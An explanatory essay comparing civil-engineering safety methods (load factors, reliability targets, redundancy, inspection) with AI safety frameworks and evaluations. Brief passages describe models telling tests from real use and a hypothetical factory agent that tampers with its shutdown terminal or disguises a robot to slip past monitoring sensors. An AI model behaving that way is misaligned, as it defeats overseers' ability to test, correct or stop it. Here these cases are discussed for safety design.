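# Safety engineering in civil engineering and what AI development could borrow from it

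## What does civil engineering do that AI development might copy?

Civil engineers plan, build and maintain fixed works such as bridges, buildings, dams and roads. Since the nineteenth century, they have settled on a set of practices that keep those works standing. Safety engineering is a broader discipline, used in aviation and nuclear power as well as construction. Safety engineers look for ways an engineered system could cause harm and try to make that harm rarer or less severe. Since the early 2000s, several computer scientists have asked whether computing, and later artificial intelligence (AI), could adopt some of civil engineering's practices.

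### One bridge, from commission to old age

Engineers designing a road bridge over a small river first estimate its loads, which are the forces and other demands it must bear. The weight of the beams and deck hardly changes, and engineers can calculate it closely from the drawings. The loads from traffic, wind, snow, floodwater and earthquakes vary. Nobody knows the heaviest queue of lorries that will ever stand on the bridge, so the engineers use an expected maximum, usually a published one.

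Next they size the parts. Every beam, pier and bolt has a resistance, which is the load at which it would fail. The engineers choose dimensions that put this resistance above the expected load by some margin. A code, meaning a set of technical rules that a public authority has made binding, prescribes how to calculate the margin. Under American rules, for example, engineers designing a staircase multiply the weight of the structure by 1.2 and the expected weight of the people on it by 1.6. The second multiplier is bigger because the weight of the people is harder to predict. A staircase that weighs 10 tonnes and might hold 5 tonnes of people must therefore resist 12 + 8 = 20 tonnes, 5 more than the expected load. Bridge codes work in much the same way but use different multipliers.

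The engineers repeat the calculation for each limit state, a condition beyond which the structure no longer does what its users require. Collapse is the obvious example, but a bridge deck that sways so much that people refuse to cross it has also passed a limit state, even if nobody has been hurt.

A second engineer then checks the calculations. In stricter arrangements, this reviewer must be independent, which means they did not make the design and do not report to the person who did. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the drawings and becomes the engineer of record, who is responsible for the design and can lose their licence over it. During construction, inspectors test concrete samples and check the steel on site against the drawings.

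After a bridge opens, its steel rusts and cracks, rivers scour its foundations, and the lorries crossing it get heavier. In the United States, a federal rule, the National Bridge Inspection Standards, has governed how states watch for these problems since 1971. The rule exists because of one collapse, which Hartmann and Weingroff describe in *Happy 50th Anniversary*, a history on the Federal Highway Administration's website. On 15 December 1967 the Silver Bridge, which had carried traffic over the Ohio River since 1928, fell under rush-hour traffic and killed 46 people. Investigators traced the collapse to a single eye-bar, one link in the chain from which the roadway hung, which had snapped at a defect a tenth of an inch (2.5 mm) deep. The head of the highway agency told Congress that the inquiry was the first to apply techniques developed for airline disasters to a highway bridge. Civil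 engineering has therefore borrowed safety methods from another field itself, and fairly recently.

Congress ordered national inspection standards the following August. The 1971 rule required trained inspectors to examine each bridge at least once every two years and states to record the findings and any recommended repairs. The first federal report, in November 1971, classed 88,900 of the country's 563,500 highway bridges as critically deficient. According to AASHTO Journal's *National Bridge Inspection Standards Turn 50*, states were still inspecting every bridge at least once every 24 months half a century later, and officials use the resulting national inventory to set funding priorities.

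The rule has also changed. It first covered only bridges on highways that received federal aid, and the government extended it to all public roads in 1979. The Mianus River Bridge in Connecticut failed in 1983, and according to STRUCTURE magazine, that failure and the research after it led to mandatory inspections of "fracture critical" bridges, in which one broken steel member could bring down part or all of the span. Hartmann and Weingroff call the programme an overwhelming success, but their account carries the name of the agency that runs it, and they do not estimate how many bridges would have fallen without it.

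Five practices run through this history, and each deals with a different way of being wrong:

- Margins cover the things an engineer knows to be uncertain, such as a weak batch of steel or a heavier lorry than anyone planned for.
- Codes let an ordinary engineer on an ordinary job use knowledge that no one could work out alone in the time available.
- Failure investigation brings in what nobody had thought of. Without it, a code can only repeat what its writers already believed.
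- Independent checking catches plain mistakes, in the calculations before construction and in the work itself afterwards. A beam that someone forgot to load in the calculation may have no margin at all.
- Personal responsibility gives one named person both a reason to refuse a bad design and the standing to do so.

### How a developer makes a frontier model, and judges it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make these models without any step that corresponds to the engineer's drawing.

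The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model of this kind. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other material. In pre-training, they run the network on billions or trillions of examples. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next output less wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes instructions for translating a sentence or finding a bug in a program. The network gains these abilities by learning patterns that help it predict the examples.

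Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, and reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Then they build the model into a product, adding filters that block harmful requests or answers, and often tools, such as a web browser, that let the model act as well as talk. They keep monitoring and updating the product after release. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

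An engineer can explain why a beam is as thick as it is, but a developer usually cannot explain from a model's weights why it answers one question and refuses the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. Models also sometimes develop abilities that no one predicted. Developers therefore find out what a model can do mostly by trying it.

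A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and in safety work it mostly tests for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that itself tests AI models, describes evaluations in which specialists write questions about biological weapons work and compare the model's answers with those of experts. Anthropic also ran "uplift trials" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it has since superseded, to measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

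A test result means little until someone has decided which results would matter. Developers do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. They publish the thresholds and the accompanying safeguards in policies generally called frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of such a threat without human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires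 them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight set out conditions under which the company would halt development. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading who may use which AI capabilities, describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. Most companies define their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave room for differences between models and for an immature science of risk assessment. METR identifies xAI and Magic as exceptions because both rely heavily on benchmark scores. A verbal threshold requires someone to judge, for example, whether a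 model gave a novice "meaningful" help.

Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a model has, so seven of the twelve frameworks commit the developer to testing in a way that does not underestimate the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It also reports that, since the previous edition a year earlier, models have more often distinguished test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

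### Who drew the comparison, and what for

The comparison between bridges and computers is older than frontier models. When the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson gave his 2002 talk *A New Focus for a New Century*, he was concerned with crashing servers and websites. Computer researchers had spent fifteen years getting more speed for the money, and Patterson wanted them to work on keeping systems running and making them easier to maintain. *Recovery Oriented Computing*, a report by Patterson, Brown and colleagues from the same research programme, complains that although performance had risen ten-thousandfold since 1982, systems "crash and freeze so frequently that people become violent".

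According to one slide of Patterson's talk, *Learning from other fields*, a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s. The slide gives no source, so the figure is best taken as a rough one. Engineers responded by studying failures as well as successes, building in redundancy so that a structure could survive the loss of a part, and designing for three to six times the calculated load. The slide ends with the question of what computing's version of that safety margin is, which Patterson listed again later in the talk as one part of his research programme.

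*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), by Kush Varshney of IBM, brought the comparison to machine learning, in which systems are trained on examples. It starts by defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities themselves are unknown, for lack of knowledge that could in principle be obtained. Standard training minimizes the average error on the training examples, which addresses risk as long as future cases resemble those examples. It does not address cases from a different population, or rare cases that the examples barely cover. This hardly matters for a video service choosing how far to compress a stream, since data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, but it matters a good deal in medical diagnosis or prison sentencing.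 For such uses, Varshney adapted four general engineering strategies, including safety reserves.

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist also at Berkeley, compared current AI to building before civil engineering existed. People put up bridges and buildings without the discipline to guide them, and some fell in ways that nobody had foreseen. Jordan thought that people building large systems to draw inferences and make decisions from data were in the same position. Helen Wright, in a 2018 notice of the essay on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, concluded that an AI that does people's work will still need periodic checks for errors, with detailed and mandatory human oversight.

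Jordan's claim assumes less than the other one from Berkeley. A field can lack an engineering discipline whether or not it will ever have anything like a safety margin, so Jordan could be right even if Patterson's question has no answer.

Some authors go further and place AI safety inside safety engineering. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) recommends considering AI safety in that broader context and draws general lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to a stronger version of the idea, under which research counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. They accept that a lot of technical work fits that description, including work on how models handle unfamiliar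 inputs. But they object that the definition would exclude philosophical work on what it means for an AI system to share human aims, as well as proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They think the field should be defined by the aim of reducing harm from AI, which both kinds of work share.

Their objection is about where the field's borders lie. It does not count against the weaker claim, which they attribute to several other authors, that lessons from safety engineering should apply to AI. The case for copying a practice from bridge builders depends only on the weaker claim, but researchers dispute even that. For instance, the AI researchers Joshua Achiam and Steven Byrnes disagree about how much the example of bridges applies to AI.

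## How do engineers decide how strong is strong enough?

The oldest answer, given on Patterson's slide, is to build for three to six times the calculated load. Engineers have since worked out what such a multiple doesn't show, and most codes now set strength differently.

### One number for everything

A structure's factor of safety is the load it can bear divided by the load engineers expect it to carry. A cable that snaps at 30 tonnes and normally holds 10 has a factor of safety of 3. Building codes usually applied the factor by setting a permissible stress. They capped the stress in a part, meaning the force per unit area inside it, at some fraction of the stress at which the material gives way. Designers added up the expected loads, calculated the stresses, and made the parts thick enough to stay under the cap.

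The fraction depended on the material. *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980), which Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos and two other engineers wrote for the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, gives the American fractions. Codes allowed ordinary steel beams to be stressed to 0.66 of the level at which steel starts to stretch permanently, a safety factor of about 1.5. They allowed timber to be stressed to only a fifth to a quarter of the strength of small, flawless samples. These fractions came from engineers' shared sense of how much each material varied. Galambos, writing for steel designers, wrote that safety factors had evolved from research and from the past successes and failures of structures.

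Designing to a permissible stress is quick, and the low stresses also kept floors from sagging or trembling, at least until stronger and lighter materials became common after 1950. But the same safety factor makes some structures safer than others. Suppose an engineer designs two concrete roofs for the same snow and the same permissible stress, one a heavy slab on beams and the other a thin folded plate. The heavy roof mostly carries its own weight, which the engineer knows closely, while the thin roof mostly carries snow, which could turn out much deeper than expected. The thin roof is therefore more likely to fail, even though both satisfy the rule.

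The method works less well when one load partly cancels another. For example, a tower's weight might compress its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi) while the design wind pulls one side of the base upwards with 500 psi, leaving a net pull of 100 psi. If the material can withstand a pull of 200 psi, the tower seems to have a factor of safety of 2. But a wind load only 20% higher than planned would pull with 600 psi, doubling the net pull to 200 psi and bringing the tower to its limit. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

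### A separate factor for each uncertainty

Limit state design replaces the single factor with several. Code writers list the limit states, and the designer checks the ones that matter for the structure in hand, usually starting with collapse. For a water tank, the first check may be for leaks. In the American version, each check on strength has the same form:

φR ≥ Σγ·Q

R is the nominal resistance, the strength the designer calculates from the specified material and the dimensions on the drawing. The resistance factor φ (phi), normally below 1, reduces R to allow for a part that turns out weaker than calculated. Q is the effect of one load on the part, such as the bending it causes in a beam. Each load has its own load factor γ (gamma), usually above 1. Σ means the designer adds up γQ for all the loads, and the reduced strength φR must at least equal that total.

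For a floor, the 1980 report proposed 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load, the same multipliers as in the staircase example. Dead load is the weight of the structure, and live load is the weight of people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes. When wind is the main threat, the sum becomes 1.2 × dead + 1.3 × wind + 0.5 × live. The live load multiplier is lower here because the worst storm in fifty years is unlikely to come when the floors are fullest.

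When the structure's weight helps to hold it down, the designer counts only 0.9 times that weight against 1.3 times the wind load. The tower must then resist a pull of 1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290 psi. It can resist only 200 psi, so the design fails the check even though it had a factor of safety of 2.

### How far a beam is from failing

Separate factors still leave open how big each one should be. To settle that, engineers needed a measure of safety that took account of scatter, and the one they adopted is the reliability index, written β (beta). In its simplest form:

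β ≈ ln(mean resistance ÷ mean load) ÷ √(V_R² + V_Q²)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and V_R and V_Q are the coefficients of variation of the resistance and the load, meaning the standard deviation of each divided by its mean. A V of 0.10 means that values typically differ from the average by about 10%. The top of the fraction grows as the average strength rises further above the average load, and the bottom grows with the scatter in both. So β is the number of standard deviations between the average design and failure.

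If the scatter follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, β also gives the chance of failure. A β of 2 corresponds to about 1 in 44, a β of 3 to about 1 in 740, and a β of 4 to about 1 in 30,000. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) recommends using 1 in 10^β as a rough first estimate.

If the code's nominal dead and live loads each cause 50 units of bending in a steel beam, the factored demand is 1.2 × 50 + 1.6 × 50 = 140 units. With a resistance factor φ of 0.9, the beam needs a nominal resistance of 140 ÷ 0.9, or about 156 units.

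Real beams and real loads differ from their nominal values, and the National Bureau of Standards collected figures on how much:

| | Average ÷ nominal value | V |
|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Largest live load in 50 years | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Steel beam in bending | 1.07 | 0.13 |

The beam's factor of 1.07 reflects steel that was on average 5% stronger than specified and test beams that carried 2% more than the formula predicted. The average resistance is therefore 1.07 × 156, or about 166. The average load is 52.5 + 50 = 102.5, and combining the scatter in the two loads gives a V_Q of about 0.13. β is then ln(166 ÷ 102.5) ÷ √(0.13² + 0.13²), or about 2.6, which corresponds to a chance of failure near 0.5% in fifty years. The Bureau's own method also used the true shapes of the distributions, including the long upper tail of live loads, and gave a β of about 2.5 for a beam like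 this.

If the beam's strength varies more, with V_R at 0.30 instead of 0.13, and every average stays the same, β falls to about 1.5 and the chance of failure rises to about 7%. (The simple formula is only reliable up to a V of about 0.30, so this figure is rough.) The beam is roughly fifteen times as likely to fail as before with the same factor of safety, so an engineer needs to know the spread as well as the margin. To get back to a β of 2.6, the designer would have to make the beam about 45% stronger.

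Measuring the spread takes a lot of testing. The 1980 figures came from published tests on full-sized beams and walls, measurements of steel, and studies of loads. Where data were lacking, engineers estimated V from the range of values they expected from experience. They also allowed for errors in their own formulas, often by judgement, so the Bureau called the resulting chances of failure "notional". A design with a β of 3 is safer than one with a β of 2 if both were calculated in the same way, but a β of 3 does not mean that exactly 1 beam in 740 will fail.

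### Choosing a target by looking at what stands

Someone still has to decide what β is high enough. The 1980 report based its answer on the buildings that engineers already trusted. It took the existing American rules for steel, concrete, timber and masonry, worked out what a typical part would look like under each, and calculated that part's β.

The results were uneven. Steel and concrete beams under ordinary floor loads mostly had a β between 2.5 and 3. Concrete beams with light reinforcement against shear, the tendency of one part of a beam to slide past the next, had a β of only about 2.0. A brick wall had a β of 7.4 if an inspector had watched it being built and 4.7 if not. Nobody had intended these differences or could have worked them out from the safety factors.

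The team then chose targets near the middle of the values it had found for common parts: 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for those with earthquakes. It looked for load factors that would bring designs as close as possible to those targets. For each material, it guessed how often different mixes of dead and live load occur in practice. It then compared the strength needed to meet the target with the strength a simple formula would give, and minimised the sum of the squared differences, giving more weight to common mixes.

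The team chose some of the factors partly for diplomatic reasons. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would accept a factor that low and set it at 1.2. For live load and snow, 1.6 and 1.7 worked about equally well, and the team chose 1.6 because it left the committees for each material more room to set their own φ.

The new rules changed typical designs very little. With φ at 0.85, a typical steel roof beam had to be 4% stronger than before, and a typical floor beam could be 4% weaker. The aim was to make reliability more consistent across designs that the profession already considered satisfactory, on the principle that codes should change slowly. The course text *Reliability Requirements* explains that code writers set the factors to meet a reliability target across a range of situations, using general assumptions, so a particular beam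 may end up above or below the target.

Calibration of this kind assumes that past practice was about right, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally do not know how much strength they have in reserve. A class of buildings could be twice as strong as necessary without the record of collapses showing it. Structures can also be too weak for decades before anyone notices, especially where damage builds up slowly. Maljaars (2022) used measured data to recalculate the European safety factors for fatigue (the growth of cracks under repeated loading) in steel bridges and found that they need to be raised.

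The low targets for wind and earthquakes show the same difficulty. The Bureau's team suspected, but could not prove, that real buildings perform better than its figures suggested, because cladding and neighbouring members share the load in ways the calculation ignored. It kept the lower values because they did not seem to be causing problems in buildings, and left the profession to justify or close the gap.

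### Choosing a target by cost

Engineers can also derive a target from the cost of failure. In the simplest version, as Vrouwenvelder sets it out, they minimise the cost of building plus the cost of failure multiplied by its probability. Each extra tonne of steel makes the building more expensive and collapse less likely, so they add steel until the next tonne would cost more than the expected loss it prevents.

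The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, which publishes a model code for probabilistic design, used this reasoning to choose the values in its *Target Reliability*. The committee calls these values tentative. Each entry below gives β and the matching chance of failure in one year.

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences of failure | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
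|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

Silos and masts go in the column for minor consequences, offices and flats in the middle column, and hospitals, theatres and major bridges in the column for large consequences. The committee separates the columns using a ratio, calculated by adding the direct cost of a failure to the cost of construction and dividing the sum by the cost of construction. If this ratio is above 10 and the possible loss is also large in absolute terms, the committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

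The most common case, in the centre of the table, has a β of 4.2. Most of the gap between this and the less strict American 3.0 comes from the different periods they cover. A chance of 1 in 100,000 every year adds up to at most 1 in 2,000 over fifty years, which is a β of about 3.3.

JCSS recommends a lower reliability target where loads or strengths are extremely uncertain (V above 0.40), as in many earthquake problems, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. It also recommends lower targets for existing structures, since strengthening a finished building costs more than specifying a thicker beam during design. A building's β therefore reflects the cost of safety as well as how much safety the owner or the public wanted.

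Once lives are at stake, someone has to either put a money value on them or set a separate limit on the risk to people, and JCSS acknowledges that the best level of safety then becomes more controversial. The Eurocodes, the common European design codes, use a target reliability index of 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary structures, 4.3 where the consequences of failure are high and 3.3 where they are low. Vrouwenvelder complains that these values ignore the cost of extra safety, although in theory they should depend on it, and that the code doesn't state whether they are based on economics or human safety. He says code writers have not solved the problem.

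### Should the probabilities replace the factors?

With β available, the old safety factor might seem redundant, and *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in the American Society of Civil Engineers' library, argues that it is. According to the paper, resistance and load both vary, so their quotient varies too, and a single value of it has no engineering significance except to show where the distribution lies. It concludes that the probability of failure should replace the factor as the only rational measure of safety. The two beams above strongly support this argument, since they have the same factor but very different chances of failing.

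The philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely the possible failures are and how much damage they would do, is good for setting priorities and judging whether a safety measure helps. The Bureau's discovery that some brick walls had a β of 7 and some concrete beams a β of 2 is an example. But in most applications, they argue, too much is uncertain for the method to give an objective probability of failure. Some dangers have no meaningful probability at all, and engineers still need safety factors for those.

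Vrouwenvelder describes structural reliability as resting on Bayesian probability, in which a probability expresses someone's degree of belief, need not be an observed frequency, and changes as evidence comes in. An engineer can then assign a probability to a poorly understood load, or even to a formula being wrong, and include it in the same calculation as everything else.

That reply works for any listed hazard, but not for one that nobody has thought of, because the calculation has no term for it. Extra strength can help there. A factor of 1.6 on live load makes the floor stronger whatever the source of the extra weight, even if the designer never imagined that use of the room. This example seems to restate Doorn and Hansson's point, but it also shows the limits of the protection. Spare strength in a beam covers unexpectedly high load or low resistance in that beam. It does not protect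 against a river washing away the soil under the foundations. And since the size of the unlisted dangers is unknown, nobody can say what factor would be enough for them.

The profession still uses both approaches. Researchers calculate the reliability index β when they write or revise a code, and designers multiply the loads by factors such as 1.2 and 1.6 without working with probabilities.

### Most failures come from mistakes

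The beam's 0.5% chance of failure in fifty years holds only if the designer calculated correctly and the builders installed the beam shown on the drawing. The JCSS targets likewise apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures due to human error or ignorance.

The new load factors handled random variation in loads and materials better than the old ones had, but they took no account of human error, which causes most structural failures. *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Influences on Structural Reliability* (Ren, Terwel and colleagues, 2019) puts the share of failures that result from human error at roughly 70–90%, citing studies from the 1980s. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023), a review of 216 publications, gives a range of 60–90%. Ellingwood, who had led the 1980 work on load factors, wrote seven years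 later in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* that most failures come from errors in planning, design, construction and use, not from random variation in loads and materials.

If the 70–90% range is right and the calculated probabilities are accurate for everything except error, structures fail about three to ten times as often as calculated.

A safety margin gives little protection against human error, as the beam shows. Suppose the designer misreads a plan and enters a live load of 25 instead of 50. The factored demand drops from 140 to 100, so the beam is built correspondingly weaker. Under the real load, β is about 0.8, which means a roughly one in five chance of failure. If the designer forgets the live load altogether, the average load exceeds the average strength and the beam will probably fail. The live-load factor of 1.6 doesn't help then, because it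 is multiplied by zero. The Canadian engineer D. E. Allen, quoted in a 2023 review by Ren and colleagues, called safety factors "essentially ineffective" against most failures due to human error. A generous factor will absorb a small error, but it doesn't affect how often people make errors or how large those errors are.

Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European codes were coming in, thought that too much emphasis on partial safety factors (the separate factors on loads and materials) disguised the real risk. They believed that adjusting those factors affects a structure's cost and how it behaves in everyday use, but that the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction.

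The percentages deserve some caution, however, because almost any failure involves a person who could have done something differently, so the share depends on where investigators stop. Ren and colleagues complain in the 2023 review that construction investigators mostly stop once they have found a "design error" or a "construction error", without asking why the mistake made sense to the person who made it. They think this habit partly explains the high percentages. Another engineer with too little time, or a project with no budget for checking drawings, can produce the same error after the person who first made it has gone. Their criticism matters more for what the profession should do about error than for the gap in the numbers, since the formula for β includes neither careless engineers nor impossible deadlines.

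Researchers have tried to include human error in the calculation. In the 2019 study, Ren and colleagues split the design and construction of a simple floor slab into small tasks and simulated each one. The program randomly generated errors in these tasks, with odds that depended on conditions such as stress and the time available. A simulated checker then had an 80% chance of finding each error and a 90% chance of correcting any it found. The remaining errors altered the slab's dimensions or strength, and the program recalculated the chance of failure. Working conditions and checking both changed that chance significantly. But the 80% and 90% figures were assumptions, so the model can't be used to determine how often real slabs fail. In 2014, Vrouwenvelder thought a useful link between the study of human error and structural reliability was still far off. In design practice, engineers try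 to control error separately, mainly through quality assurance and checks by other people.

### Bending before breaking

Engineers also prepare for the possibility that their calculations are wrong, by choosing structures that fail gradually or only in part.

Redundancy means that a structure has more than one path by which its loads can reach the ground. If four identical cables share a load equally and one snaps, each of the remaining three must carry a third of the load instead of a quarter. A normal margin may cover that 33% increase. The Silver Bridge had no second path, so one broken eye-bar could bring it down. Vrouwenvelder uses the broader term robustness for the requirement that local damage must not grow into total collapse, whatever caused the damage. Because it applies regardless of cause, the requirement is useful against error and unforeseen hazards. A designer can remove a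 column from the model and check whether the floors above would stay up without first deciding whether a lorry, an explosion or a bad weld destroyed it.

Ductility is the ability of a part to bend or stretch far before it breaks. An overloaded steel beam sags rather than shattering as glass would. Designers can make a reinforced concrete beam ductile by limiting the amount of steel in it, so that the steel stretches before the concrete crushes. The beam then cracks and droops, which gives the people underneath a chance to get out or prop it up.

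Ductility also makes redundancy work better, because a part that stretches still carries load while its neighbours take up the excess, instead of snapping and passing its whole load to them at once. But redundancy has limits, since four cables from the same bad batch of steel, or four that have rusted over the same period, may all fail when the first one does.

Code writers can require extra strength in parts that fail suddenly. The National Bureau of Standards illustrated this with a target β of 3.0 for parts that give warning before they fail and 3.5 for parts that do not. It compared two kinds of concrete column. One has a continuous spiral of steel around its upright bars and fails gradually. The other has separate hoops around the bars and fails abruptly. For short columns of the same concrete, with the same average strength and the same scatter, φ was about 0.75 for the spiral and about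 0.67 for the hoops. An engineer who chose the hoops would therefore need about 12% more nominal strength for the same load.

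## What would a margin of safety be for an AI system?

Patterson asked what computing's version of a safety margin would be, and Varshney offered an answer in one of the four strategies he adapted for machine learning. He had in mind programs that approve loans or help diagnose patients, not general-purpose models like today's, so his proposals are now of historical interest.

### Four strategies from 2016

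Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship that doesn't use hydrogen needs no equipment to stop hydrogen from igniting. In machine learning, the hazard is that a model may rely on quirks of its training data that will be absent in real use. Varshney proposed using only inputs that cause the outcome, and models simple enough for people to read, so that they can spot and remove such quirks. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining an unreadable model afterwards doesn't make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that the model uses. Today's frontier models are too complex for people to read in this way.

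Safety reserves are the factors and margins of structural design. Varshney's version compares a model with the best model that anyone could have built if they had known the conditions of use in advance. Write θ for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the expected harm from model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the expected harm from the best possible model. The designer looks for the model that makes the worst value of this ratio as small as possible:

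R(h, θ) ÷ R*(θ)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a diagnostic program will be used at one of two hospitals, but nobody knows which. The best possible program would misdiagnose 2% of patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second. Program A would misdiagnose 6% and 11%, and program B 4% and 13%. Both average 8.5%, so the average gives no reason to prefer either. But at worst, A would make three times as many mistakes as the best possible program, while B would make twice as many, so B has the better margin of safety. This method protects only against conditions the designer lists. It would not cover a third hospital with very different patients, just as a bridge calculation does not cover an unlisted hazard.

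Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops doing its job, like a train that halts when the driver lets go of the dead man's switch. A model can do this by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Designers usually have it decline when a case lies close to the line between two answers, such as "will repay" and "will default". That works where training examples are plentiful, but where there were none, the position of the line is a guess, and an answer may be no more reliable when the case lies far from it. Varshney would therefore send every rare combination of features to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a person needs time to step in, so a system that acts within milliseconds can only stop.

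Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney suggested using software that helps non-specialists avoid mistakes in choosing data and setting up tests, and making code and data open so the public can inspect them.

### Three for a bridge, five metres for an agent

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, used a bridge to think about a hypothetical AI agent that runs a car factory. People can change the agent's goals or switch it off through a special terminal. Holtman designed a safety layer to reduce the agent's incentive to interfere with them and proved mathematically that the layer has certain properties. But the proof holds only inside a model of the world. In a real factory, the computer could lose power, or the agent could drive a robot into the computer.

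Bridge designers face a similar gap between the design and the finished bridge. They simulate the bridge under many plausible conditions and add a safety factor, say 3. Holtman interprets the 3 as a sum of uncertainties. The manufacturer has good figures for how much the steel varies. Records of past weather and traffic also help, though they leave doubt about the extremes. Oscillations in the deck are harder to account for, because wind, traffic and the bridge can affect one another in ways that neither formulas nor simulations predict well. Holtman expects such feedback to be even harder to model in a system that learns by interacting with people.

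Holtman's counterpart to the 3 is five metres of mostly empty space around the agent's computer, monitored by sensors. The agent's own scoring applies a penalty when any new object enters the space. Holtman capped the reward for making cars at twice the expected production rate and made the penalty just large enough to cancel whatever the agent could gain by tampering. An enormous penalty would be worse, because the agent would put all its resources into guarding the computer and might endanger harmless passers-by.

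No measurements support the five metres, and Holtman compares the difficulty of choosing such numbers to that of choosing the 3. He thinks society settles these questions through safety cultures, the written and unwritten rules a profession uses to decide what science alone can't. The American team was working within such a culture when it set the dead load factor at 1.2 because it doubted the profession would accept 1.1.

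Holtman also describes a failure that extra distance would not prevent. In this example, the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot before sending it to the computer. The agent's training included no spotted robots, and it wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss this one, so the penalty does not deter it. Ten metres of empty space would be no better than five, because the margin allows for uncertainty about distance, not for errors in the agent's prediction.

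### What developers keep in reserve

Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per hour of flight because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, notes that AI lacks historical data, familiar ways of failing, and good models of how people and AI systems interact. Most developers therefore set their thresholds on capability, which is easier to test, and treat it as a rough proxy for risk. The margin of safety is then the gap between a model's capability and the level at which that capability becomes dangerous.

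Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a factor of safety. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level it sets an alert threshold, which should warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind calls this margin a safety buffer. It has to allow for changes between assessments, just as a bridge's margin has to allow for changes in the two years between inspections. If models improve faster than expected, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels, which cover significant but less severe risks at lower levels of ability.

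The passages on the buffer do not give its size. They also let the company move the alert after a model has triggered it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable when the original alert was badly placed, but it lets a company that wants to release the model decide whether its own alert was too sensitive.

Anthropic once used a numerical margin, a "6× buffer", but dropped it in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also dropped a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Instead, it told testers to match the effort expected of adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would raise the scores. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science of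 evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. It does not say in the changelog why it had chosen six.

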